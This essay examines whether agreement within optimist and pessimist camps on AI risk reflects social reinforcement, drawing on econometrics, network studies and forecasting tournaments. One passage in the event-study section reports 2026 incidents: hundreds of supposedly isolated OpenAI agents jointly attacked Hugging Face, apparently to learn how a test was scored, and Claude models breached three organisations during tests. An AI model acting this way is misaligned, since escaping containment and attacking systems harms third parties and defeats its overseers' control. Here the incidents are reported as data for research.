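# Measuring conformity in optimistic and pessimistic beliefs about AI risk

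## The two sides and what a conformity signature is

People who build, study or write about artificial intelligence disagree over whether it could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. They also tend to fall into groups that share views on related questions. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe likely will often want slower development, worry about the free release of powerful models and expect machines to surpass human abilities soon. Someone who thinks it unlikely will often take the other side on at least two of these. What would show that a group's members agree about AI risk for social reasons, rather than because they drew the same conclusion from the same evidence?

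Many people already believe that others in the AI debate are conformists. Guillaume Verdon, the best-known advocate of faster AI development, has repeatedly called effective altruism, a charitable movement in which fear of AI is common, a "death cult". *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* (Dodds, February 2024) reports that a businessman called Verdon's own movement a cult. Verdon and his allies think the whole tech world has become a monoculture, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Critics of AI safety research call it a cloistered field whose members come from a few elite universities. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) records this complaint as part of a stereotype it does not endorse. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) criticizes a belief common to both sides, that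 AI will transform everything, and calls such beliefs "cult-like".

"Cult" is mainly an insult, but it can also be treated as a hypothesis. Testing it requires some idea of who the groups are and a definition of what they are accused of.

### The camps

The *safety communities* are the researchers, forums and organisations that take catastrophic AI risk seriously and work to reduce it. The oldest of them grew up online. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, turned to the subject in 2005. A year later, he and the economist Robin Hanson started a blog that was the forerunner of LessWrong, the main forum of the "rationalists", who try to reason with less bias. Xataka's *Racionalistas, altruistas eficaces y aceleracionistas* summarises their central argument that a superintelligence with goals unlike ours could destroy us without hating us, simply because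 we were in its way.

Effective altruists, who debate on the EA Forum, describe their movement as a search for the best ways to help others. They began with charitable causes such as malaria nets. Many then turned to AI because they reasoned that if future generations count as much as the present one, preventing extinction saves more lives than anything else. Dedicated safety organisations include the Center for AI Safety, which in May 2023 published a warning about extinction that leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed. Andrew Critch, who runs a safety research firm, told Dodds that "we're absolutely facing an extinction threat from the way we're handling AI".

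*Effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, is an online movement that favours the fastest possible AI development. It started as banter on 31 May 2022, when a Twitter user announced that he had "just invented a new philosophy with the boys" and a friend replied with the name, a pun on effective altruism (the exchange is archived on Know Your Meme). That July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* ("Beff Jezos" was Verdon's pseudonym). They base their account of progress on physics, arguing that the universe favours matter that captures and uses energy, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are all instances of that process. They add that adaptation depends on variety and that central control suppresses variety, so people should be free to find out through markets what a new technology is good for.

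Not every supporter accepts the physics. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, told Dodds that for him e/acc is about current practical problems, while the engineer Rohan Pandey spoke of the "thermodynamic will of the universe". The founders deny opposing safety work as such. Bayeslord said that e/acc values alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, though he prefers to call it reliability engineering.

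Techno-optimists are a broader group. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" on the website of his firm, a16z. He equates growth with progress and holds that societies must grow or die. He also argues that slowing AI will cause deaths, and that allowing deaths AI could have prevented is "a form of murder", a phrase that both Fortune (2023) and Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) highlighted. A month later Vitalik Buterin (2023), who works on blockchains, used the same label for a different view in *My techno-optimism*. He sees dangers behind humanity and several paths ahead, some of them bad, and he doubts that pursuing profit will lead to a good one.

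Open-source advocates want anyone to be able to download, run and alter AI models. They often argue that if a handful of companies keep the strongest systems to themselves, those companies will decide what everyone else may know and do. A person can hold this view whether they think catastrophe is likely or unlikely.

Sceptics of current methods doubt that today's machine learning will ever produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or surpasses people at any task. They rate the risk of an AI takeover as low because they see no AI system in development that could take over.

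Some forecasters who give low estimates of AI risk belong to no particular movement. They tend to start from how rarely events of this size happen, or from how past predictions of doom turned out, and then adjust.

### Why "optimist" and "pessimist" are coarse labels

An accelerationist and a safety researcher both expect AI to become enormously powerful, while a sceptic of current methods doesn't. Axios observed in 2023 that the people who want a pause and the people who want no limits both think AI will determine civilisation's fate. But the accelerationist agrees with the sceptic that AI is unlikely to kill everyone, although the sceptic rejects the accelerationist's reasons for thinking so.

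Accelerationists, open-source advocates and sceptics hold different views, so pooling them into one "optimist" group produces a wide range of opinion even if the members of each camp all agree with one another. A researcher could mistake that range for evidence that optimists think independently. It is therefore safer to speak of *optimist camps*, meaning groups that rate catastrophic AI risk as low or favour faster development.

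The label "pessimist" is no more precise. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, thinks generative AI has no positive use, according to Fortune, and her objection is to the power of large technology companies. Many academics who study bias, surveillance or working conditions dismiss talk of both salvation and extinction as hype. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former rationalist, called the quarrel between effective altruists and accelerationists "a family dispute" in conversation with Dodds. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, an essay hostile to both movements, adds that most people who care about responsible AI development are not effective altruists. Bristow and colleagues studied another supposed divide, between AI ethics and AI alignment, and concluded that the two stereotyped groups overlap, have internal disagreements and leave out many positions.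 Even a map of AI accounts on X, discussed in a later section, has five groups rather than two.

The boundaries of the two sides have since become even less clear. Brühl's *Wie KI-Bremser und Beschleuniger sich bekämpfen* reported in September 2026 that the fear of AI endangering humanity had become mainstream, and quoted Senator Bernie Sanders, who ranks the potential danger above that of nuclear weapons. Reaching the same conclusion as the safety communities does not make Sanders a member of them.

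Some people label themselves, which makes them easier to count. Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising* describes how "e/acc" spread through Twitter display names and biographies, among both investors and ordinary users, and counts at least seven sub-labels within it. A profile tag is better evidence of which group someone wants to be associated with than of what they believe.

### Belief packages, cruxes and P(doom)

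A *belief package* is a set of positions on separate questions that people tend to hold together. Bristow and colleagues list some of the questions on which people in this debate divide: whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether openly released models will pose a significant risk, and whether AI companies profit from talk about extinction. A person could in principle answer these in any combination, but if knowing one answer lets you guess the rest, the answers form a package. *Constraint* is the technical term for how well one of a person's beliefs predicts the others.

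A *crux* is a question whose answer would change someone's view of AI risk. Bristow and colleagues offer a good candidate: whether people will be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. Alignment researchers generally expect that they eventually will, while ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. This difference leads to disputes about urgency, money and how much regulation is proportionate. Cruxes make conformity harder to identify, since one honest disagreement about a crux can produce a whole set of other disagreements.

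*P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term began half as a joke, but people now use it seriously. Surveys differ in the exact event and date they ask about. A 10 percent chance of extinction by 2100 is a different claim from a 10 percent chance of humanity losing control at any time, which has no deadline and need not involve any deaths. Two people who both say "10 percent" may therefore disagree considerably about how dangerous AI is.

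### Social reinforcement

*Social reinforcement* happens when someone adopts, keeps or strengthens a belief because of other people's approval or example, beyond what those people's evidence warrants. The last condition matters most because other people's opinions are often good evidence.

Social psychologists distinguish two ways a group can influence its members' views. Under *informational influence*, people change their views because they take other people's views as evidence. For example, a driver slows down before a bend because three oncoming cars flash their headlights, and she is right to do so even though she hasn't seen the obstacle herself. Under *normative influence*, people change their stated or actual views to gain approval or avoid a penalty. For example, a man who was bored by a film hears all his friends praise it and says he liked it. If he says so often enough, he may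 come to believe it.

Only normative influence is plainly a fault when the aim is to get the answer right. The headlights are evidence because they go on more often when there is something in the road, whereas the friends would be just as warm towards a man who agreed with them if the film were terrible. Similarly, a student who raises her P(doom) because three researchers she trusts hold high figures has learned something about AI risk. If she raises it because people at lunch go quiet when someone gives a low figure, she has learned only about their attitudes. The same goes for a start-up founder who stops mentioning risk because investors roll their eyes.

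Informational influence can go wrong too. If the three researchers all took their figure from a fourth, the student has counted one opinion three times and moved too far. That excess is social reinforcement under the definition above, even though nobody sought approval or feared a penalty. Telling the student where the figures came from ought to correct her error, but telling the man with the film that his friends have poor taste probably would not stop him from conforming.

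The charge of self-interest is separate from the charge of conformity, though people often make them together. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told Dodds that e/acc lets highly paid researchers feel good about automating other people's jobs. He may be right, but a researcher with shares in an AI company could flatter himself in the same way even with no group to conform to.

The founders of e/acc have given two accounts of how it spread, which differ on the point at issue here. Both appear in *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), an informal transcript of a live audio discussion. Bayeslord says the beliefs were "already there in a lot of people", and that he and his friends just gave them a joke label. If so, e/acc gathered people who already agreed. Verdon says he wanted to spread "a viral ideology of positivity" among talented friends who had become depressed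 from reading LessWrong, and to engineer a culture in which people support one another. If that worked, the group changed what its members believed. Both accounts could be partly true, and someone who only watched the label spread on Twitter could not tell which was closer to the truth.

### Conformity signatures

A *conformity signature* is an observable pattern that is more likely if social reinforcement is at work than if it is not:

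$$\frac{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{reinforcement})}{P(\text{pattern} \mid \text{no reinforcement})} > 1$$

The further the ratio is above 1, the stronger the evidence that a group displaying the pattern is socially reinforced. In a hypothetical case where 60 in 100 socially reinforced groups display a pattern and 30 in 100 other groups do too, the ratio is 2. An observer who began at even odds should then move to two to one, which is a real shift but far from proof. A pattern that nearly every group displays has a ratio close to 1, so it is almost no evidence, even if it looks sinister.

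Which side is the more conformist is itself a matter of dispute, and a later section deals with it. Five patterns are the usual candidates for a signature:

1. *Clustered probability estimates*: the members' P(doom) figures have low *dispersion*, meaning that they lie close together, on a question where the evidence leaves room for a wide spread.
2. *Correlated but logically unrelated beliefs*: a person's view of AI risk predicts his or her views on matters that have no bearing on it.
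3. *Shared phrasing*: members use the same wordings, examples and analogies, where people who had reached the view separately would have found their own.
4. *Low internal dissent*: members seldom contradict one another or their leading figures in public, and they practise *deference*, which is adopting another person's estimate in place of one's own or mixing it in.
5. *Closed networks*: members mostly follow, cite and answer each other, to a degree that *homophily*, the ordinary tendency to form ties with people like oneself, does not account for.

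## Why agreement alone does not show social reinforcement

Members of a group can agree about AI risk without having influenced one another. Five colleagues who put P(doom) at 15 percent may have copied the figure from whoever said it first, but they may also have read the same report, or become colleagues because they already worried about AI. A critic who wants to show social reinforcement has the difficult task of making these other explanations less likely.

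### Rival explanations

The simplest alternative explanation for agreement is *shared evidence*. Two researchers who have never met may both raise their estimates of AI risk after reading the same test results, in which a model deceived the people testing it, just as two economists may both lower theirs after studying the same list of technological scares that came to nothing. In practice, though, people often get their evidence through people they know. If a safety researcher reads only alarming papers because those are the ones her colleagues pass round, the evidence is real, but she will raise her estimate too far if she doesn't allow for how her colleagues selected it.

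Beliefs can also go together because of a *logical connection*. Someone who expects machines to surpass people within five years, and who thinks nobody knows how to control such machines, has a good reason to want slower development. Someone who thinks current methods will never produce AGI has no reason to want a pause to prevent a takeover. Either person could have reached their combination of views without being influenced by anyone else.

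A *common underlying belief or temperament* can produce a package of views that have no logical connection to each other. Someone who distrusts central authority may oppose licences for AI developers, support open models and suspect companies of exaggerating the danger to keep out competitors. None of these views implies the others, but that distrust makes all three more likely. A later section covers partial correlation, a way of checking how much of a package such an attitude accounts for.

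Some people also *join because they already agree*. A student who has worried about superintelligence since she was fifteen finds LessWrong at nineteen and stays. Nearly everyone on the forum shares her fear, but the forum didn't cause it. Bayeslord described e/acc as spreading this way.

Finally, agreement can come from *influence within the group*. A graduate might join a safety organisation with a P(doom) of 5 percent and say 30 percent a year later, or an engineer might stop mentioning risk after joining a start-up full of accelerationists. Even these changes are social reinforcement only to the extent that they go beyond what the new colleagues' evidence warrants.

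Several explanations can apply to the same person. If a student joined LessWrong because she agreed with it, her estimate of AI risk may still drift from 20 percent to 40 percent after she joins. It is therefore worth testing whether social reinforcement accounts for a substantial part of a group's agreement, since it will rarely account for all or none of it.

### What one pattern is worth

The likelihood ratio from the previous section gives a way to do this. Suppose an observer starts at 50 percent that a group is socially reinforced. She then finds that its members' estimates cluster tightly. Suppose also that 80 percent of socially reinforced groups would show such clustering, and 60 percent of other groups would. All these numbers are illustrative. By Bayes' rule, her new probability is

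$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.40}{0.70} \approx 57\%$$

She has learned only a little. The most important figure is the 60 percent, which accusers tend to leave out. It is the weighted average chance of clustering across all the rival explanations. If shared evidence has a weight of 0.4 among the rivals and produces clustering 70 percent of the time, it contributes 0.28. If the other three rivals have a weight of 0.2 each and produce clustering 60, 50 and 50 percent of the time, they contribute 0.12, 0.10 and 0.10, which brings the total to 0.60.

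Suppose the observer overlooks these other explanations and assumes that people in any group that isn't conformist each reason from scratch with different information. She might then think clustering only 10 percent likely without reinforcement. The same observation would raise her probability of reinforcement from 50 percent to 89 percent. This mistake may explain much of why "they all think the same" seems like strong evidence of conformity.

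The five signatures are probably not independent, so multiplying their ratios would overstate the evidence. If they were independent and each had a ratio of 4 to 3, finding all five would multiply the odds by about 4.2 and take her from 50 percent to 81 percent. But people who join a group because they already agree will, for that reason alone, have similar estimates, correlated beliefs, few quarrels and ties mostly to each other. Multiplying the ratios would then count one cause several times, the same error the student made by counting one researcher's opinion three times.

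A pattern that the rival explanations rarely produce would be more useful. If it had an 80 percent chance of appearing under reinforcement and a 5 percent chance otherwise, seeing it once would raise an observer's confidence in reinforcement from 50 percent to 94 percent. Economists and statisticians have explained in some detail why such a pattern is hard to find by watching people.

### The reflection problem

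One might hope that enough data on people's opinions would reveal how much the group influences them. The economist Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, showed that it often can't, even under generous assumptions. In a simplified version of his model, applied here to P(doom), a person's expected estimate depends on her group's average and on her own circumstances:

$$E(y \mid x, z) = \beta\,E(y \mid x) + \gamma z$$

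Here $y$ is her estimate, $x$ is the group she belongs to, and $z$ is something that affects her view directly, such as how much technical research she has read. $\gamma$ measures the effect of $z$, and $\beta$ measures the influence of the group. If $\beta$ is zero, the group's average does not affect her estimate.

The difficulty is that the group's average consists of its members' estimates, and the same equation produced those. Averaging both sides over the group and rearranging gives

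$$E(y \mid x) = \frac{\gamma\,E(z \mid x)}{1-\beta}$$

In an invented example, everyone on a safety forum has read the same ten papers, nobody in a comparison group has read any of them, and the forum's average P(doom) is 20 points higher. This gap equals $\gamma/(1-\beta)$, where $\gamma$ is the papers' direct effect on a reader's estimate and $\beta$ is the change in a member's estimate for each one-point change in the group average. The papers could raise estimates by 20 points with no group influence, by 10 points with $\beta$ at 0.5, or by 5 points with $\beta$ at 0.75. All three explanations fit the gap exactly, and surveying more people in the same two groups would not distinguish them. Manski called this the reflection problem because the group average that supposedly influences members is itself made up of their estimates.

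The solution is to find groups that differ in how much their members have read on average, but where some forum members have skipped the papers and some outsiders have read them. In Manski's terms, group membership and reading must be "moderately" related. If everyone in a group has read the same amount, the problem above remains. If the groups don't differ in their reading, their averages won't differ either, which leaves no variation between groups to analyze.

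Testing for social reinforcement requires knowing which group influences a person's beliefs. An engineer at an AI company might be influenced by her colleagues, by LessWrong or by forty accounts on X. Manski showed that researchers cannot identify the group from data on behaviour alone, and that unless they already know it, they cannot tell whether social influence exists at all. He also assumed that no unmeasured differences between the groups affect the answers, which is hard to believe when comparing accelerationists with safety researchers.

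Manski distinguished this kind of influence from another that is easily confused with it. A researcher's P(doom) may rise because her colleagues' figures are high, or because her colleagues are machine-learning specialists who can explain a technical result to her. In the second case, it might have risen just as much if they had kept their estimates secret. He thought the general difficulty of telling such influences apart helped explain why many economists could go on dismissing social effects while sociologists treated them as fundamental, since data on behaviour could not readily settle the dispute. Two AI camps that accuse each other of conformity could face the same problem.

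### Who spoke first

Besides showing who agrees, social media record who follows whom and when each person said what. Shalizi and Thomas (2010) proved in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* that, in general, even these records can't establish that one person influenced another. For example, if Omar posts a high P(doom) in March and Nadia, who follows him, posts one in June, we can't conclude from that alone that she got it from him.

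Their proof needs only one awkward fact, which is that some lasting trait the researcher hasn't measured affects both whom people follow and what they say. Let the trait be distrust of large companies. Omar's post in March is a sign of his distrust. Because people tend to follow those who resemble them, his distrust is a sign of Nadia's. And her distrust makes a high figure in June more likely. Omar's post therefore predicts Nadia's even if she never saw it:

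$$Y_{\text{Omar}} \leftarrow X_{\text{Omar}} \rightarrow A \leftarrow X_{\text{Nadia}} \rightarrow Y_{\text{Nadia}}$$

Suppose a hidden trait, distrust, shapes both whom people follow and what they post. Two strangers picked at random would usually have unrelated levels of distrust, but the levels become related once a researcher looks only at pairs where one follows the other, as any study of followers does. Their posts can then agree even if neither person influences the other. Controlling for a person's earlier posts doesn't remove this problem, because they reveal distrust only imperfectly. Assuming that all the relationships are linear doesn't remove it either. The researcher has to measure the part of the trait that shapes whom people follow or the part that shapes their opinions, or else make strong assumptions about both.

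Shalizi and Thomas illustrate why friends might act alike with the question parents ask about jumping off a bridge because a friend did. If Ian and his friend Joey both jump, Joey may have inspired Ian. But they may have become friends because they both like jumping off bridges, or because they met through a love of roller coasters and the same taste for thrills explains the jumping. Or they may both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in November 1940, when it is collapsing and jumping is safer than staying. Similarly, a safety researcher might say that people in her community agree because they are all responding to a real danger, while an accelerationist might say that the community attracts people who enjoy being frightened.

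Hidden traits are difficult to measure, and researchers can't easily tell whether they have measured all the relevant ones. In a 2009 study of people who adopted an online service, Aral and colleagues matched users on 46 characteristics. Shalizi and Thomas point out that an unmeasured trait could still account for some of the apparent influence. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) adds that available network data are very unlikely to include enough of the right characteristics. For example, an archive of posts about AI might show that a man follows Yudkowsky but not that he was already a pessimist at school.

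Some researchers have tried to use the direction of ties to distinguish influence from shared traits. If Nadia follows Omar and he doesn't follow her, influence should run from him to her, whereas a shared trait should produce the same estimated effect in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas tested this on a simulated network of 400 people in which nobody influenced anybody. Each person had a hidden trait, preferred friends with a similar trait, and tended to name as a friend someone near the middle of the range. Over 5,000 runs, the estimated effects in the two directions still differed, and the same one was larger in about 77 percent of runs. So finding this kind of asymmetry between a prominent accelerationist and his followers doesn't show that he persuaded them.

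Copying between neighbours can also look like the effect of a personal trait. In a second simulation, Shalizi and Thomas gave people one of two fixed traits and made ties more likely between people with the same trait. They then assigned each person an opinion by coin toss. At each step, one person copied the opinion of a random neighbour or, rarely, took the opposite one. After a few hundred steps, the trait predicted the opinion, although it had played no direct part in forming it. In one run the association reversed and later reversed again. A survey taken while either association held would have made it look as if people with one trait were naturally drawn to one opinion.

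A difference in AI opinions between professions may come from social influence rather than temperament. Suppose engineers turned out to be more optimistic than philosophers. Someone could explain this by saying that engineers like to build things. But engineers mostly talk to engineers, and if a few influential ones had been pessimistic, the rest might have been too, and the explanation might have been that engineers know how often machines break. A group can't use the proof to defend itself against the charge of conformity, because the proof implies that agreement alone shows neither that the members influence each other nor that they don't.

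### Experiments on influence

Manski named two sources of evidence besides behaviour: people's own accounts of why they act, and experiments that assign people to groups at random. People's accounts can be unreliable, as when the founders of e/acc gave two different accounts of the same movement. Random assignment is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's temperament. If only the people who see their peers' opinions change their own, seeing those opinions caused the change.

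*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students in Zurich. The students sat in separate cubicles, in sessions of 12, and estimated six quantities, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006, five times each. For two of the questions, they saw no one else's answers. For another two they saw the group's average after each round, and for the last two they saw everyone's answers. The researchers varied which questions were in each condition, and paid students for accuracy but not for agreeing.

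The students' estimates converged when they could see one another's, but hardly at all when they could not. The group's answer did not become significantly more accurate. Often the estimates had narrowed around a wrong value, so the truth lay near the edge of their range or outside it. The students who saw others' estimates still became more confident than those who had learned nothing about them.

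It would be wrong to conclude that the students were foolish to listen. Lorenz and colleagues use an identity that holds for any set of estimates $x_i$ with mean $\bar{x}$ and true value $\theta$:

$$\underbrace{(\theta-\bar{x})^2}_{\text{collective error}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}_{\text{diversity}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (\theta-x_i)^2}_{\text{average individual error}}$$

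If diversity falls and the collective error stays the same, the average individual error must also fall. A student with a wild guess did better by moving towards the others. But the convergence misleads an outsider who takes twelve similar answers for twelve separate pieces of evidence. A policymaker who asks a dozen AI researchers for their P(doom) faces the same problem if the researchers have been comparing figures for years.

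The students faced little social pressure. They were anonymous and unfamiliar with the topic, and no expert told them what to think. But their first answers, given before they had seen anyone else's, hint at some pressure. These answers seemed more spread out when the students knew nobody would see them. Lorenz and colleagues suggest it is possible that some students guessed cautiously to avoid standing out. Similar caution could affect anyone who states a P(doom) in public.

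### When influence helps

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) gave the main reply in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*. They agreed that people's estimates become more alike when they exchange them, but argued that the effect on accuracy depends on who can see whose estimates. They randomly assigned people to a control group, a decentralised network in which everyone had the same number of contacts, or a centralised network in which one person was much more visible than the rest. In the decentralised networks, the average estimate became more accurate.

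The group's average improved because people who began closer to the truth tended to revise less. Suppose the true value is 100 and three people guess 100, 140 and 180, for an average of 140. If each moves halfway towards the mean of the other two, they end at 130, 140 and 150, and the average is still 140. If the person who guessed 100 doesn't move but the others do, they end at 100, 140 and 150, and the average falls to 130. In a centralised network, however, the group moves towards its most visible member's estimate, which may be badly wrong.

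*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants in 99 groups and found that no one network was best for every question. Decentralised influence did better when the first estimates were roughly symmetrical, but more centralised influence did better when a few guesses were far too high, because a few extreme guesses can distort an equal average.

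For AI risk, these results mean that influence alone isn't evidence of error. Twenty researchers who swap estimates as equals might improve on their first guesses, while a forum where everyone defers to one writer might not. But the improvement in Becker's experiment came from accurate people revising their estimates less. P(doom) has no known correct answer, so nobody can check whether the people who don't revise their estimates are accurate or just stubborn. Almaatouq and colleagues likewise studied only positive quantities with known answers. Guesses about those quantities could be absurdly high in a way that guesses about P(doom) can't, because a probability can't exceed 100 percent.

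### The same people in parallel worlds

Estimates of Swiss murders are little help in explaining how people come to hold whole sets of beliefs. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) studied this more directly in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, using two experiments with 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans. They wrote 20 statements on issues that had not yet become partisan, such as robot lawyers and great books, and divided the participants at random among ten separate "worlds". In eight worlds, participants could see which party had so far been more likely to agree with a statement. In the other two, they could not.

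In the first experiment, influence more than doubled the gap between the parties. Among people who identified strongly with a party, the average difference in agreement rose from about 10 percentage points to 29. More surprisingly, for 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats agreed more than Republicans in at least one world and less in at least one other. For example, Democrats favoured a statement about genetic information in two worlds, and Republicans favoured it in two others.

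The first few people to answer had a large effect on later answers. The split among the first ten correlated at 0.67 with the split among everyone who came later. The split in the worlds without influence predicted the later split less well, with a correlation that the paper gives as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another. Influence also created correlations between unrelated opinions. Of the 190 pairs of statements, 129 were significantly correlated in at least one of the eight worlds, but the correlations in one world explained on average only 3 percent of the variation in those of another. For example, in world 3, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies tended to deny that life would be better in 100 years, while in world 8 they tended to affirm it.

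A package of beliefs can form through social influence alone and still seem coherent to the people who hold it. It is unclear whether the packages in the AI debate formed that way. Macy and colleagues chose issues on which people had few settled opinions and asked them to answer "As a Democrat" or "As a Republican". In the second experiment, participants first had to explain their party's likely position and predict which party would agree more, with a $100 prize at stake. Influence was weaker, and the opinions people gave without it became a better predictor than the first ten answers. Someone who has spent five years reading about alignment is probably harder to influence than someone new to an issue.

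Nobody can rerun the AI debate several times from the start, but as a rough substitute, researchers could compare communities that formed with little contact, perhaps in different languages. If pessimists in all of them also distrusted open models, shared evidence or logic would be a good explanation. If pessimists in some of them supported open models, the usual combination of beliefs would look more like an accident of who spoke first. The comparison would be imperfect because the best-known writers on AI risk have readers in many countries.

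### Designs that would work for AI risk

The most direct test is a panel study, in which the same people answer the same questions before and after they join a group. Suppose, using invented numbers, that future members of a safety group start with an average P(doom) of 20 percent, while similar people who never join start at 8 percent. A year later, the averages are 26 and 10 percent. The group cannot have caused the original 12-point gap, because that gap existed before anyone joined. Members' average then rose by 6 points and non-members' by 2, so the group can account for at most about 4 points of the members' rise.

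Even those 4 points are uncertain. In Shalizi and Thomas's first simulation, people with more of the hidden trait also changed faster, although nobody influenced anyone else. Someone who is about to join a safety group may also be growing more worried already. Surveying people several times before they join would show whether they were. It would be better to study a course or fellowship that has more qualified applicants than places and selects among them by lottery, because the winners and losers would then differ only by chance. A similar programme for start-up founders could test whether spending time with accelerationists lowers people's estimates.

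A panel with a lottery would show that a group changed its members, but not whether it did so with good evidence. To study that, a researcher could borrow from Lorenz and randomise what people see. Participants would first give a private P(doom) for a fixed event and date. Each would then see their own camp's average, the other camp's average, one of these averages without a label, or no figure. If people move further towards a figure when it is labelled as their own camp's, they are responding to the source as well as the number, though they might have sensible reasons for trusting that source.

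Two additions would help to separate the kinds of influence. The researcher could tell half the participants, truthfully, that the three estimates they saw all came from one original source. Those participants should change their own estimates less than the others. If they change them as much, they are giving their peers more weight than the evidence warrants, which is social reinforcement. The researcher could also tell a random half in advance that their answers would appear under their names. A difference between named and private answers would point to normative influence. The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration was similar in that concerned and sceptical forecasters debated AI risk, but it did not randomise in this way.

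### News that reaches both camps

An event study uses a piece of news that people in every camp will hear about in place of an experimental intervention. The researcher measures opinions before and after it, and looks at who changes their mind and when.

The AI-agent security incidents of 2026 are a promising case. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed an attack on its systems. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) traced it to a swarm of OpenAI's own agents. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached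 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

If people mainly respond to shared evidence, both camps should move in the same direction soon after reading its details, though not necessarily by the same number of percentage points. Suppose a piece of news is 1.5 times as likely in a world where AI will cause a catastrophe as in one where it won't. A person at 40 percent should then go to 50 percent, while a person at 2 percent should go only to about 3 percent. Both have given the news the same weight, but an analyst comparing percentage points could conclude that the worried camp panicked and the complacent camp ignored it. The comparison should therefore use odds.

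If a logical connection explains the agreement, beliefs should change in a particular order. People who change their minds about whether anyone can control autonomous agents should then change their minds about regulation or the release of powerful models, and people who don't change their minds about control should keep their other views. If temperament explains most of the agreement, people should interpret the same reports differently from the start. METR thought the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring worked. A worried reader may notice that hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack nobody had asked for, while a relaxed reader may notice that they were trying to understand a test and that better containment might have stopped them. A measure of temperament taken in June should predict these readings, even among people who belong to no group.

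If people mostly join groups they already agree with, the camps' averages could shift without anyone changing their mind. A worried open-source advocate might start posting on the EA Forum and raise or lower the average P(doom) there. Only a panel that follows the same people could detect this. If camps instead influence their members, members should wait to settle on a view. Their first private reactions should vary, then converge after well-known figures in their camp comment, with the largest changes among those who saw the comments. Even then, the comments might have contained a good argument, so the researcher would also want to know whether an anonymous version was equally persuasive.

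The disclosures came in stages over several weeks, alongside much other AI news, so it would be hard to attribute a change in belief to any one of them. As of early October 2026, no published survey appears to have asked members of both camps the same questions before and after July. A survey started now would depend on people's memories of what they believed in June, and people who have changed their minds often misremember their old views. Dated posts could supply some of the missing evidence, but they record only what people were willing to say in public, and those who post after dramatic news are unlikely to be typical of either camp.

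## Clustered probability estimates

Nobody has yet run most of those designs on AI risk, but researchers do have a handful of surveys and forecasting projects in which people stated a P(doom). Before calling a group's figures suspiciously close together, a critic has to define "close together", and the conclusion depends largely on that definition.

### Percentage points and log-odds

The simplest measure of dispersion is the range, from the lowest estimate to the highest. It depends on only two answers and tends to grow as more people answer, so a range among 11 forecasters isn't comparable with a range among 75. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the group's mean, uses everybody's answer, though a few extreme answers affect it a lot. The interquartile range covers the middle half of the answers and leaves out the extremes.

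A researcher can calculate any of these in percentage points or in *log-odds*. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Raising an estimate from 1 to 2 percent roughly doubles the odds, from 1:99 to 1:49, and increases the log-odds by 0.70. A rise from 50 to 51 percent is also one percentage point, but it increases the log-odds by only 0.04.

Percentage points are suited to decisions based on the estimates. A minister deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe can treat one chance in a million and one in a hundred thousand as roughly the same, since both are close to zero. Log-odds are better for measuring how differently two people have interpreted the evidence, for the same reason that reactions to news are best compared in odds.

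Log-odds seem a better choice than percentage points because a charge of conformity is about how people reached their views. Percentage points also make people who think catastrophe very unlikely look tightly clustered, mostly as a matter of arithmetic. If everyone in a group puts the risk below 1 percent, no two estimates can be more than one point apart, however independently people reached them.

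### Two attempts to make forecasters agree

The best data for a worked example come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. The tournament brought together experts on various threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. In *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute credited both groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future".

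In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12 percent and the chance of extinction at 3 percent. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster put the chance of catastrophe at 2.13 percent and of extinction at 0.38 percent. The participants had four months to argue and an incentive to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's estimates.

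Some readers suspected that the two sides had not engaged with each other enough. The institute responded with a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, and a version was published in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025). The researchers called the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would change their minds.

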